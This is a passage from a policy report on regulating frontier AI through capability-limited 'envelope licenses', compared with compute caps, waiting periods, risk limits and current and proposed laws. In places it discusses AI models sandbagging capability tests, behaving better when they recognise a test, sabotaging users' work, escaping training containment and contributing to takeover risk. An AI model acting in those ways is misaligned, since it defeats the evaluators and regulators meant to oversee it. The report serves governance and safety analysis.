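|---|---|---|
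| Did growth exceed the limit? | The test counted copies of the genome, which can come from dead virus, and the difference had disappeared by the end | NIH concluded that growth had probably exceeded tenfold |
| Had EcoHealth already reported it? | Yes, the same experiment was in its April 2018 report | NIH experts thought it was more likely a different experiment |
| Was the notice late? | NIH never said how quickly it wanted to know | A progress report is not immediate notice, but NIH had not defined the process or timeline |
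| Why was the final report late? | NIH's website locked EcoHealth out | System logs showed no lockout |

EcoHealth is partly right about the wording. The 2016 clause set no deadline for sending the data, though the 2018 version said "immediately". If EcoHealth's date for the experiment is right, the experiment also fell in the grant year whose notice omitted the clause. The laboratory notebooks might have shown which experiment it was, but NIH never received them. EcoHealth said the Wuhan institute held them and that political tension had cut off communication.

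On May 15, 2024, HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding and proposed a longer ban. It cited the late report, the missing records and the failure to notify NIH about the virus. The suspension came almost five years after the grant year in question ended, too late to reduce any risk from the experiment.

An AI license could avoid most of these disputes with more precise terms. It should specify the test and the number of attempts, set the notice deadline in hours, and keep the halt clause in every renewal. The evaluator should hold its own copy of the results so that the regulator does not depend on a distant contractor. The license should also suspend permission to continue if results are missing. NIH, by contrast, renewed EcoHealth's grant in July 2019, two months before the crucial report was due.

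### Chips that need a license

A regulator could also build the halt into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip performs certain operations only if it has a valid cryptographic license. The regulator would sign each license with a secret key. The chip would check the signature, count the operations it performed and stop when the license's allowance ran out.

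Suppose Tarn trains on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, so a license for 5 × 10^25 operations lasts about two weeks. If a model fails its test, the regulator refuses the next license and the cluster stops when the current license runs out. A one-day license would stop it sooner, but any delay in renewal would leave the chips idle.

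Such chips could report how much computing power a developer had used, how it had connected its chips and roughly where they were. They might also help verify the data and training methods. Capability is much harder to detect, because computing power is a poor guide to it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding capability tests through a second processor, which would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed case and check everything going in and out. The processor could require regular tests during training and stop training if the model exceeded a threshold. It might also block the chip unless it received an update every three months. If someone tried to open the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

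The capability test is the weakest part of this design. Petrie and colleagues call making tests reliable for models trained to underperform a very difficult open problem. Secure hardware can guarantee that a test ran as specified, but it can't fix a bad test. For the first licensed chips, it would be simpler to have an embedded evaluator run the tests and the regulator renew the license after a good result.

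Selective halts are difficult too. A chip that stops all operations also stops safety testing and use of older models, and distinguishing these from training would require detailed information about the work the chip is doing. Limiting how many chips can work together might help. The developer could then test a model on small groups of chips but could not train a large one.

The technology was still at an early stage in 2025. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop held in August 2024 and mostly set out open questions, including how to protect trade secrets and resist tampering by governments. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their design would work, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Security features on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips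 would.

Even a finished design would leave older chips without the lock, and whoever controlled the signing key could shut down a large part of the industry. An envelope license introduced now would have to rely on evaluators, logs and legal penalties, though hardware could later make it harder to ignore a halt.

### Evidence for a higher limit

What a developer needs to prove depends on the result of the investigation.

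| Finding | Evidence needed | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A larger test puts the model within the limit | Resume under the old limit |
| The limit was unnecessarily low | New evidence that danger begins at a higher score | Raise the limit |
| Real crossing, with better safeguards | Safeguards hold up when outsiders use the new model to attack them | Raise the limit for specified uses |
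| Real crossing, with no new safeguards | None available | Return to models within the old limit |

The most likely argument for raising a limit is that safeguards have improved, and some safeguards are easier to test than others. A regulator can hire skilled attackers, give them the new model and see whether they can steal its files or break out of its training environment. It is much harder to show that a model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching.

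Suppose the regulator wants to know how often a model sabotages its users' work. If it finds no sabotage in *n* independent tests, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 tests without a failure. That result would still be compatible with up to 100 acts of sabotage in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test, which is a poor assumption for current models.

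Zach Stein-Perlman raised the broader objection in a comment on Manheim's post about Pachocki's proposal. He wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that a method is unlikely to appear soon. Pachocki's own view partly supports this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at that speed responsibly for much longer. His proposed milestone, a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, is concrete, but someone would still have to show that the successor works.

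Stein-Perlman is right if a restart requires proof that the model is safe in general. But a regulator could ask a narrower question, such as whether Tarn can train version 3 for another two weeks on isolated computers without losing control of it. OpenAI met a condition of roughly this kind after its September pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes a return to frontier training with stronger containment, which the company had attacked using its strongest models.

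OpenAI judged its own evidence, and containment is only part of safety. But the example shows that a developer can produce useful evidence in about four weeks if the question is narrow enough. A regulator could restore permissions in stages, with each stage providing evidence for the next. It could first allow training on isolated computers, then use by a few staff on ordinary tasks, and only later AI research and release.

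Staged restarts become less reliable as models improve. A model that can find unknown flaws in operating systems may also find one in its container, and evidence from a weaker model is a poor guide to whether it will. Staged restarts are therefore most useful when a model's capabilities are well below the dangerous level.

### Indefinite halts and routine waivers

When capabilities are near the dangerous level, the regulator may have to refuse every request as long as the evidence remains weak. The halt then has no end date, while rivals abroad continue and researchers at home keep finding methods they can't fully use. The regulator will face growing pressure to approve something.

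Waivers can add up to a dangerous increase even if each one looks harmless. Suppose the regulator raises Tarn's limit by 7 tasks after each halt because the previous model caused no accidents. The limit goes from 40 to 47, then 54, then 61, which is above the estimated danger level of 60. A lack of accidents at 54 is weak evidence that 61 is safe, particularly if the newer model has different kinds of abilities.

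Repeated applications create a similar risk. If the regulator has a 10 percent chance of approving each request to continue with an unsafe model, a developer that applies every 90 days has a 34 percent chance of getting approval within a year. The regulator should accept a new application only when the developer has new evidence. It should also publish the required tests before the first halt, when nobody knows which company they will hurt.

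If the best available evidence can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, a strict regulator will stop some safe models for years, and a lenient one will eventually approve a dangerous one. A government unwilling to accept a long halt should admit that its limit only triggers a review. It would then have to rely more on security and slower deployment.

### The incentive not to find a crossing

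The more a halt would hurt a developer, the less the developer wants to discover that it needs one. In an essay, OpenAI's leaders said their September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, though it was voluntary and fairly short. The Rupture Brief notes that the essay named no outside verifier.

Suppose Tarn's staff suspect that a model has crossed the capability limit, but no scheduled test has detected it. Reporting it would lead to a 90-day halt. If they stay silent and the evaluator has a 50 percent chance of finding out later, the penalty must set Tarn back more than 180 days for reporting to lose less time on average. If the regulator reviews self-reported crossings in 30 days, the penalty only has to exceed 60 days.

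A faster review for honest developers is therefore worth having, as long as the standard of evidence stays the same. Letting the company keep its older models in use also reduces what it loses by halting. Neither measure helps if staff avoid checking whether a model has crossed the limit, so the evaluator has to run its tests on schedule even when the developer sees no reason for them.

Governments can have the same incentive. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters after OpenAI's September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. An official who shared that view might question the test or delay the confirmation. It would be safer for the evaluator's score to trigger the halt automatically, so that a politician who wanted work to continue would have to lift it openly and give reasons.

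## Alternatives: compute caps, waiting periods and risk limits

While version 3 is under a mandatory halt, Tarn's researchers can still run small experiments, improve their training methods and collect data. When the regulator raises the limit, they can apply all of it at once. Some critics therefore want governments to slow AI research itself instead of limiting what finished models can do.

### Research that continues during a halt

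In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called restricting the creation of overly capable models "a fundamentally bad way to do pacing", because companies keep accumulating better algorithms. He thinks the United States would probably end its slowdown suddenly if China stole those algorithms. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research or, as a second choice, delay their use of new models.

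Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call the unused progress an "overhang". If a regulator relaxed its limit, or a company broke it, the company might soon get close to where it would have been without any limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees a similar problem with limits on pretraining, since companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

A little arithmetic shows how much a halt can lose this way. Suppose that research continues at a fraction *f* of its normal speed during a halt of *H* days, and that the developer then quickly applies everything it has learned:

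lasting delay = (1 − *f*) × *H*

If Tarn's research runs at 70 percent of its normal speed during a 30-day halt, the lasting delay is only 9 days. Tarn normally gains about 0.6 tasks a day, so it would end the halt with 12.6 tasks' worth of unused progress. If the regulator then let it resume training version 3, which scored 47, Tarn could apply that progress within two weeks, on top of its usual gain of 8 tasks. The model would reach about 68 before the next regular test, above the estimated danger level of 60. A 14-day gap between tests is therefore riskiest in the weeks after a restart.

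The overhang can also make a limit harder to enforce. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that both chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt. Reaching the forbidden level therefore costs less every year, so more companies and countries can do it, and each gains more by breaking the rule.

The best reply comes from Larsen and colleagues themselves, who say that the extra time can still be worth the faster progress later. They add that the jump may never come if the limit lasts or the regulator lifts it gradually. An envelope license is meant to lift the limit gradually. If the evaluator tests often enough to catch it, Tarn's unused progress carries it only to the next limit, where it has to stop again.

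A capability limit also delays development at a more useful point than a constant cap on computing power. The AI Futures Project expects most of the delay from such a cap to come while models are still fairly weak, and would prefer more of it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. A regulator can set a capability limit at the level where it thinks a delay will be most valuable.

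Neither reply addresses theft, because a thief does not have to stop at the next limit. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and stolen methods would shorten that time. I find the objection convincing against a year-long halt at a company with poor security, but much less convincing against a 30-day halt at a company that tests daily after it restarts.

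The alternatives create overhangs too, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge. A company under a compute cap can move its chips back to research once the cap ends, and a company under a waiting period owns stronger models than its researchers are allowed to use. The compute cap has the advantage that its overhang is harder to steal, because a thief can copy an algorithm or a model but not a data center.

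### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. In August, AI Futures Project proposed that companies use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for other research. If the customers' share were 100 percent, the rule would amount to a pause, though companies could still prepare training data in advance and their staff could find cheaper ways to run existing models.

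The group would phase in the safety requirement, starting at about 5 percent and raising it once the publication rules worked. The starting share would be low enough to do little harm if a company spent all of it on capability research.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how an auditor could check a cap. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals. In their illustration, the share of compute for capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research, so a company can't avoid the cap by giving a project a safety purpose.

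On their website for the proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects the company classified as unrelated to capability. They don't think the basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than its allowance.

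A cap expressed as a percentage also weakens as companies buy more chips. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress assumes that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post that modifies the model. A company that cut its research share from 64 percent to 15 percent would lose more than three quarters of its research computing power at first. With 2.8 times as many chips each year, it would be back at the original amount in

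ln(64/15) / ln(2.8) = 1.4 years

A cap on the absolute amount avoids this. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests limiting AI research to as little as 10 percent of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, or even to nothing.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls caps of this kind input limits. He thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he finds them fairly easy to game. For example, a company could split into several smaller ones, each with its own allowance. The slowdown essay mentions this tactic and proposes counting related companies together to prevent it.

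That essay also explains that a cap takes effect slowly, because less research now means fewer new methods later. In the meantime, a company can still put its whole allowance into one enormous training run. The essay proposes a separate cap on single runs as a backstop, plus a tax on research computing that rises as a company approaches its cap. Its only estimate, for one company in one year, is that final training runs used about a tenth of research computing power, so a rule that covered only those runs would leave most research untouched.

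Extra safety research may bring much of its benefit without taking computing power from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used an economic model in which the computing power for extra safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Where full-speed development would bring a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowered that chance to 51 percent. Where it would bring a 25 percent chance, the chance fell to 14 percent. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by no more than one additional percentage point.

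Those results depend on the model's assumption about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. Gan also assumes a regulator that limits how long any capability may be delayed, so the comparison provides little evidence about a slowdown of several years. But a cap that slows research and a requirement to fund safety work are different policies, and the finding suggests that the funding requirement may account for more of the benefit.

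### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company may finish and sell a stronger model, but may not use it for AI research until a fixed time has passed. AI Futures Project suggested nine months after the end of training, and Westover suggests six. Amodei's plan for legislation would start with perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait as an experiment.

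The rule has more effect when AI improves quickly, without anyone having to measure the speed. If AI improves by 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, a 90-day wait would keep researchers about 7 points behind the newest model, or 14 points if it improves twice as fast. AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, because if they are right, the rule will have little effect on companies.

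Customers might also get new models before a company's own researchers do, which would give outsiders a chance to find problems first. A model with a tendency to sabotage AI research, or to give its successor its own goals, would not have the opportunity until later.

It is easy to check when a model finished training but harder to check what staff use it for. An auditor has to decide which tasks count as AI research and whether to make exceptions for safety testing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that checking use also requires a verified account of all the company's computing power. Otherwise, staff could run the new model on chips the auditor does not know about, or get the same help from another company's new model.

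The law must also define what counts as a new model. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose the law treats a gain of 10 research tasks as significant, and Tarn produces five versions that each solve 8 more tasks than the last. If the law compares each version only with the previous one, Tarn could gain 40 tasks without waiting. The law should instead compare each version with the strongest model that has completed its waiting period, so that small gains add up.

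### How much time each option might buy

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several of these policies. Most of the figures below come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The compute cap estimate comes from Larsen and Dean, who call it rough. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI.

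| Policy | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
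| 15 percent cap on research computing | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that a company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so the actual delay could easily be much shorter or longer.

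The six-week delay is the best numerical support for the overhang objection. The company stops one pretraining run but keeps doing research, and only about 6 percent of the delay lasts. In the earlier formula, that would make *f* about 0.94. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

However, the six-week delay happens once and the 14-day wait applies to every improvement, so comparing them isn't fair. The delay also differs from a halt under an envelope license, because a company that postpones one pretraining run can still improve its existing models through post-training and use them for research. Tarn isn't allowed to do either with any model above its limit, so its research should slow down more.

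The model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. In ronbodkin's version, AI improves only slowly at judging whether an apparent research success has real value, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If that judgment improves as fast as in the original model, the date moves to June 2027. This 20-month shift is several times as large as the effect of the 60–90 day wait.

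The choice affects the delays as well as the dates. If AI contributes less to research than the AI Futures Project expects, keeping new models away from researchers slows them down less. I trust the model's broad finding that repeated limits on research cause longer delays than postponing one training run, but I wouldn't use these numbers to choose between a 60-day and a 90-day wait.

### Risk limits and safety cases

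A risk limit caps the estimated chance that a company will cause a catastrophe, whatever its models score on tests. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors with employee-level access each estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. The limit might be a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

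The group calls this limit enormously high and compares it with the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The limit comes from an example in which racing at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of an AI takeover, and a government could cut that risk to around 40 percent without falling behind China. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent.

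By the same calculation, if the companies slow down and take 30 months but use their full allowance every month, the total risk rises to 60 percent. A government that sets a monthly limit would therefore need to limit the total risk as well.

Nobody can check such estimates against experience in time. A company would have an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe if the true risk were 1 percent a month, and still a 54 percent chance if it were 5 percent. The choice of assessors could also decide the result. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.8 and 3 percent, the average is 1.3 percent and the company fails. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.5 percent and it passes.

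A related approach, which Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, relies on an argument instead of a number. A company has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors find the safety case unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

In August, the AI Futures Project considered a well-run system of risk assessments the ideal way to regulate AI. Such a system would reward companies for particular precautions, such as using a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. It would also require a company that caught a model misbehaving to withdraw it, whereas a compute cap would only slow the company down. But the group warned that companies would put heavy pressure on assessors, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

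Westover thinks those dangers are decisive for now. Like Stein-Perlman, he doubts that anyone can yet produce convincing evidence of safety, so he expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgments and companies to continue with official approval. He compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. He also points out that other countries will find a promise to stop later less believable than a costly slowdown today.

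The comparison with braking also applies to envelope licenses, where the safety margin is the stopping distance. Tarn's original margin of 20 tasks proved too narrow. A regulator can widen the margin, but this can't make up for weak security. If a company's methods are easy to steal, the regulator has reason to slow its research even when all its models are within the limit.

### Compared with an envelope license

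| | Speed of decision | Ease of checking | Main way to game it | Response to an unexpected jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope license | Days to confirm a crossing, weeks or months to allow a restart | Hard, because evaluators have to bring out a model's full ability | Weak tests or hidden ability | Halts the model once a test detects the jump |
| Compute cap | No decision for each model | Moderate, with complete logs | Mislabeling research or using outside chips | None, unless someone tightens the cap |
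| Waiting period | Immediate, once a model counts as new | Easy for dates, moderate for use | Secret use or many small upgrades | Delays the model's use in research, but not its training or release |
| Risk limit or safety case | Probably weeks or months for each assessment | Very hard, because it depends on judgment | Persuasive arguments or friendly assessors | Potentially strong, but only after a new assessment |

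An envelope license has an advantage when a model improves unexpectedly. If Tarn's next version jumped from 34 tasks to 58 with the same computing power, that would not trigger a compute cap. A waiting period would keep the model away from AI researchers but not from customers or thieves. The license would stop the model's training and use as soon as a test revealed the jump.

The advantage disappears if the test misses the jump, but a compute cap or a waiting period still slows the company down because neither depends on a capability score. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, which always applies, from conditional pacing, which applies only when a test or an assessment triggers it. An envelope license is conditional, so adding an unconditional rule would partly protect against bad tests.

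Lifland prefers compute caps to another of Amodei's ideas, blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds when safety and security have not improved enough. That idea is close to an envelope license. Lifland expects disputes over how the government would use the power to block models, but he still wants it to have that power because he thinks leaving the decision to companies would be worse.

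### What to combine

Leicht recommends combining three kinds of rule in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require companies to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits restrict how much progress they can make at a time. An envelope license includes two of these. The distance between one capability limit and the next is a speed limit, and the review before a restart is a safety gate. The license has no input limit, so research can keep advancing during a halt.

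Leicht also warns that if nobody prepares a workable design, governments will probably use cruder measures, such as shutting down a company or banning all new models. That is a reason to prefer a simple combination that a government could introduce soon.

A waiting period is the easiest addition. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks his proposed capability measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. The measures could define what counts as a significantly stronger model, and the wait would give evaluators time for slow tests, such as trials with people, before the model starts helping to build its successors.

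Waiting periods can overlap, unlike a review that must finish before work continues. With a 90-day wait, Tarn could still train 26 versions a year, compared with 3.5 under case-by-case review. Tarn's researchers would work with models about three months old, so each version might improve less than before.

A compute cap could start automatically when a halt begins, much like the if-then rule the Institute for Progress proposed. Tarn's license could require it to move most of its research compute to customers and safety testing until the regulator decides. If that slowed its research from 70 percent of normal speed to 35 percent, a 30-day halt would leave 6 tasks' worth of unused progress instead of 13. The lasting delay would rise from 9 days to about 20.

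The drawback is a larger penalty for crossing the limit, which gives Tarn another reason to hide a high score. A permanent cap avoids that but slows the company even when its models are far below the limit. A mild permanent cap that tightens during a halt might be a reasonable compromise.

Risk assessments fit best after a model crosses a capability limit. Assessing every version's risk would bring back the delays of case-by-case review, whereas a halt after a crossing gives assessors time and a specific model to examine. They could also review the whole company once or twice a year, including dangers that no existing test covers. Another use for their work, suggested in the slowdown essay, is to let companies with approved safety cases use more computing power for research.

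All of these combinations need the same records. An evaluator can't confirm that Tarn has stopped training version 3, or kept a new model out of research, if Tarn owns chips that nobody has counted. Lifland therefore wants verified compute disclosures before companies or governments agree on any way to slow development. An envelope license could require these disclosures from the first day, while the regulator is still writing the tests for its capability limits.

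## Legal powers and regulator capacity

No law in force in the European Union or the United States lets a regulator issue an envelope license. Existing laws require frontier developers to assess risks, publish safety policies and report incidents, but they don't limit capabilities or require developers to get permission to continue training. Some bills before the US Congress would go much further, and one contains a usable procedure for halting a model and lifting the halt.

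### Laws already in force

The EU AI Act gives its regulator the most power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model, fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission does not approve models before release, and its strongest measures apply to sales, so a developer that lost the European market could go on training.

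It is unclear how far the Act covers models that only a developer's staff use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer can argue that this exemption covers everything it does with an unreleased model. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat a provider's later work on a pretraining run as part of the same model. On that view, if Tarn sells version 1, the Act covers versions 2 and 3 from the same run while they are still internal. An unreleased model from a new pretraining run might fall outside the Act, but an envelope license would need to cover that model from its first saved version.

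California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Neither state approves models or can order a company to halt when it crosses one of its own thresholds.

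China requires a form of approval at release. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they don't cover internal deployment.

Federal review of new frontier models in the United States is voluntary. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported in June that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up the reviews. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 came later that month. A company can decline a review, but one that depends on the government's goodwill may feel it has little choice, and it has no license to cite if officials keep asking for more time.

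### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

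The result would be case-by-case review with fixed capability limits. No company could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans, hack into computers by bypassing restrictions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

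That wording doesn't specify a score, so Tarn's version 1, which solved 22 of 100 research tasks, might already have the first trait. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw current frontier models. The criticism is fair, although supporters of a pause may not see outlawing those models as a flaw.

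The ban on possession also creates a problem for testing, because a developer whose test reveals one of the traits already possesses a forbidden system. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Refusing to test might also count as reckless, so a developer might not escape liability by avoiding tests. But a developer that found a trait would probably consult its lawyers before telling the regulator. Under an envelope license, crossing a capability limit is legal as long as the developer reports it and stops.

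The bill could still lead to something like a pre-approved capability limit. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system in which the department's secretary decides what counts as "advanced" AI and adjusts the threshold as the technology improves. If the secretary chose a test score as the threshold, companies could in effect develop any AI that scored below it without a permit.

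Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won a majority in the next Congress, but Wilkins thinks the party's moderates may not support it. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might back.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had published seven weeks earlier. That draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

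The bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid a fee. This resembles a license, but the bill gives the government no grounds for refusing a complete and truthful statement. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is at most about 1 percent of a large developer's AI spending, because a company counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

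The emergency powers in section 8 are much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce may order the suspension or restriction of the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order also covers modified copies of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its output. The order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison. An envelope license could use most of these terms unchanged.

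Section 8 is poorly suited to enforcing a capability limit, because a limit with a safety margin stops work before danger is imminent. Tarn has to halt at 41 tasks, although danger begins at around 60. A determined Secretary might still try to use it. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present, even if the disaster is some way off. A court would have to decide whether that reading leaves the word "imminent" with any meaning.

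The bill would also exclude many of the strongest models. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the government may raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. The emergency power would not apply to such a model, however dangerous it became.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the government, for routine oversight. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire one. The verifier judges whether, with the company's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard sets no fixed limit on risk, since it allows a more useful model to carry more.

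### Other proposals

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks between three senators. Their draft would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing products, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

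The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which appeared on the same day. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, a law creating licenses with pre-approved capability limits should refer to section 8, or developers would argue that a halt was unenforceable.

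Anthropic's bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less room to act. The Next Web reported that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under section 8, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it in court later. A model that gains 0.6 research tasks a day would gain about 13 more during three weeks in court.

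Amodei bases his plan for legislation on five principles. Companies would have to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and control how fast the most advanced models progress. He had already called in June for a power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Of these proposals, the proposed power to block models that outpace their safeguards comes closest to an envelope license, but the plan is still an outline, not a bill.

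| Law or proposal | Covers internal models | Requires approval | Sets a capability limit | Allows a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | No | No | Of sales, not training |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Through policies and reports | No | No, companies choose thresholds | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Yes, for advanced AI | Six forbidden traits | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No, only registration | No, companies choose thresholds | In an emergency |
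| Senate draft | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | Of releases |
| Amodei's principles | Yes | Not for every model | Thresholds for blocking | Yes |

### Staff, access and tests

An agency that issues envelope licenses needs permanent testers as well as reviewers. The earlier estimate of 90 reviewers per developer assumed four risk areas and many overlapping reviews. If work stops during each review, reviews don't overlap, and about ten people can handle them. This report assumes that an envelope license needs those ten reviewers plus twelve testers to run tests and write new tasks. Twelve is twice the number of METR employees at Anthropic.

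| Regime | Versions a year | Reviewers | Testers | Staff per yearly version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review of releases | 26 | 90 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Case-by-case review of development | 3.5 | 10 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Envelope license, one version in six crosses | 12.6 | 10 | 12 | 1.7 |

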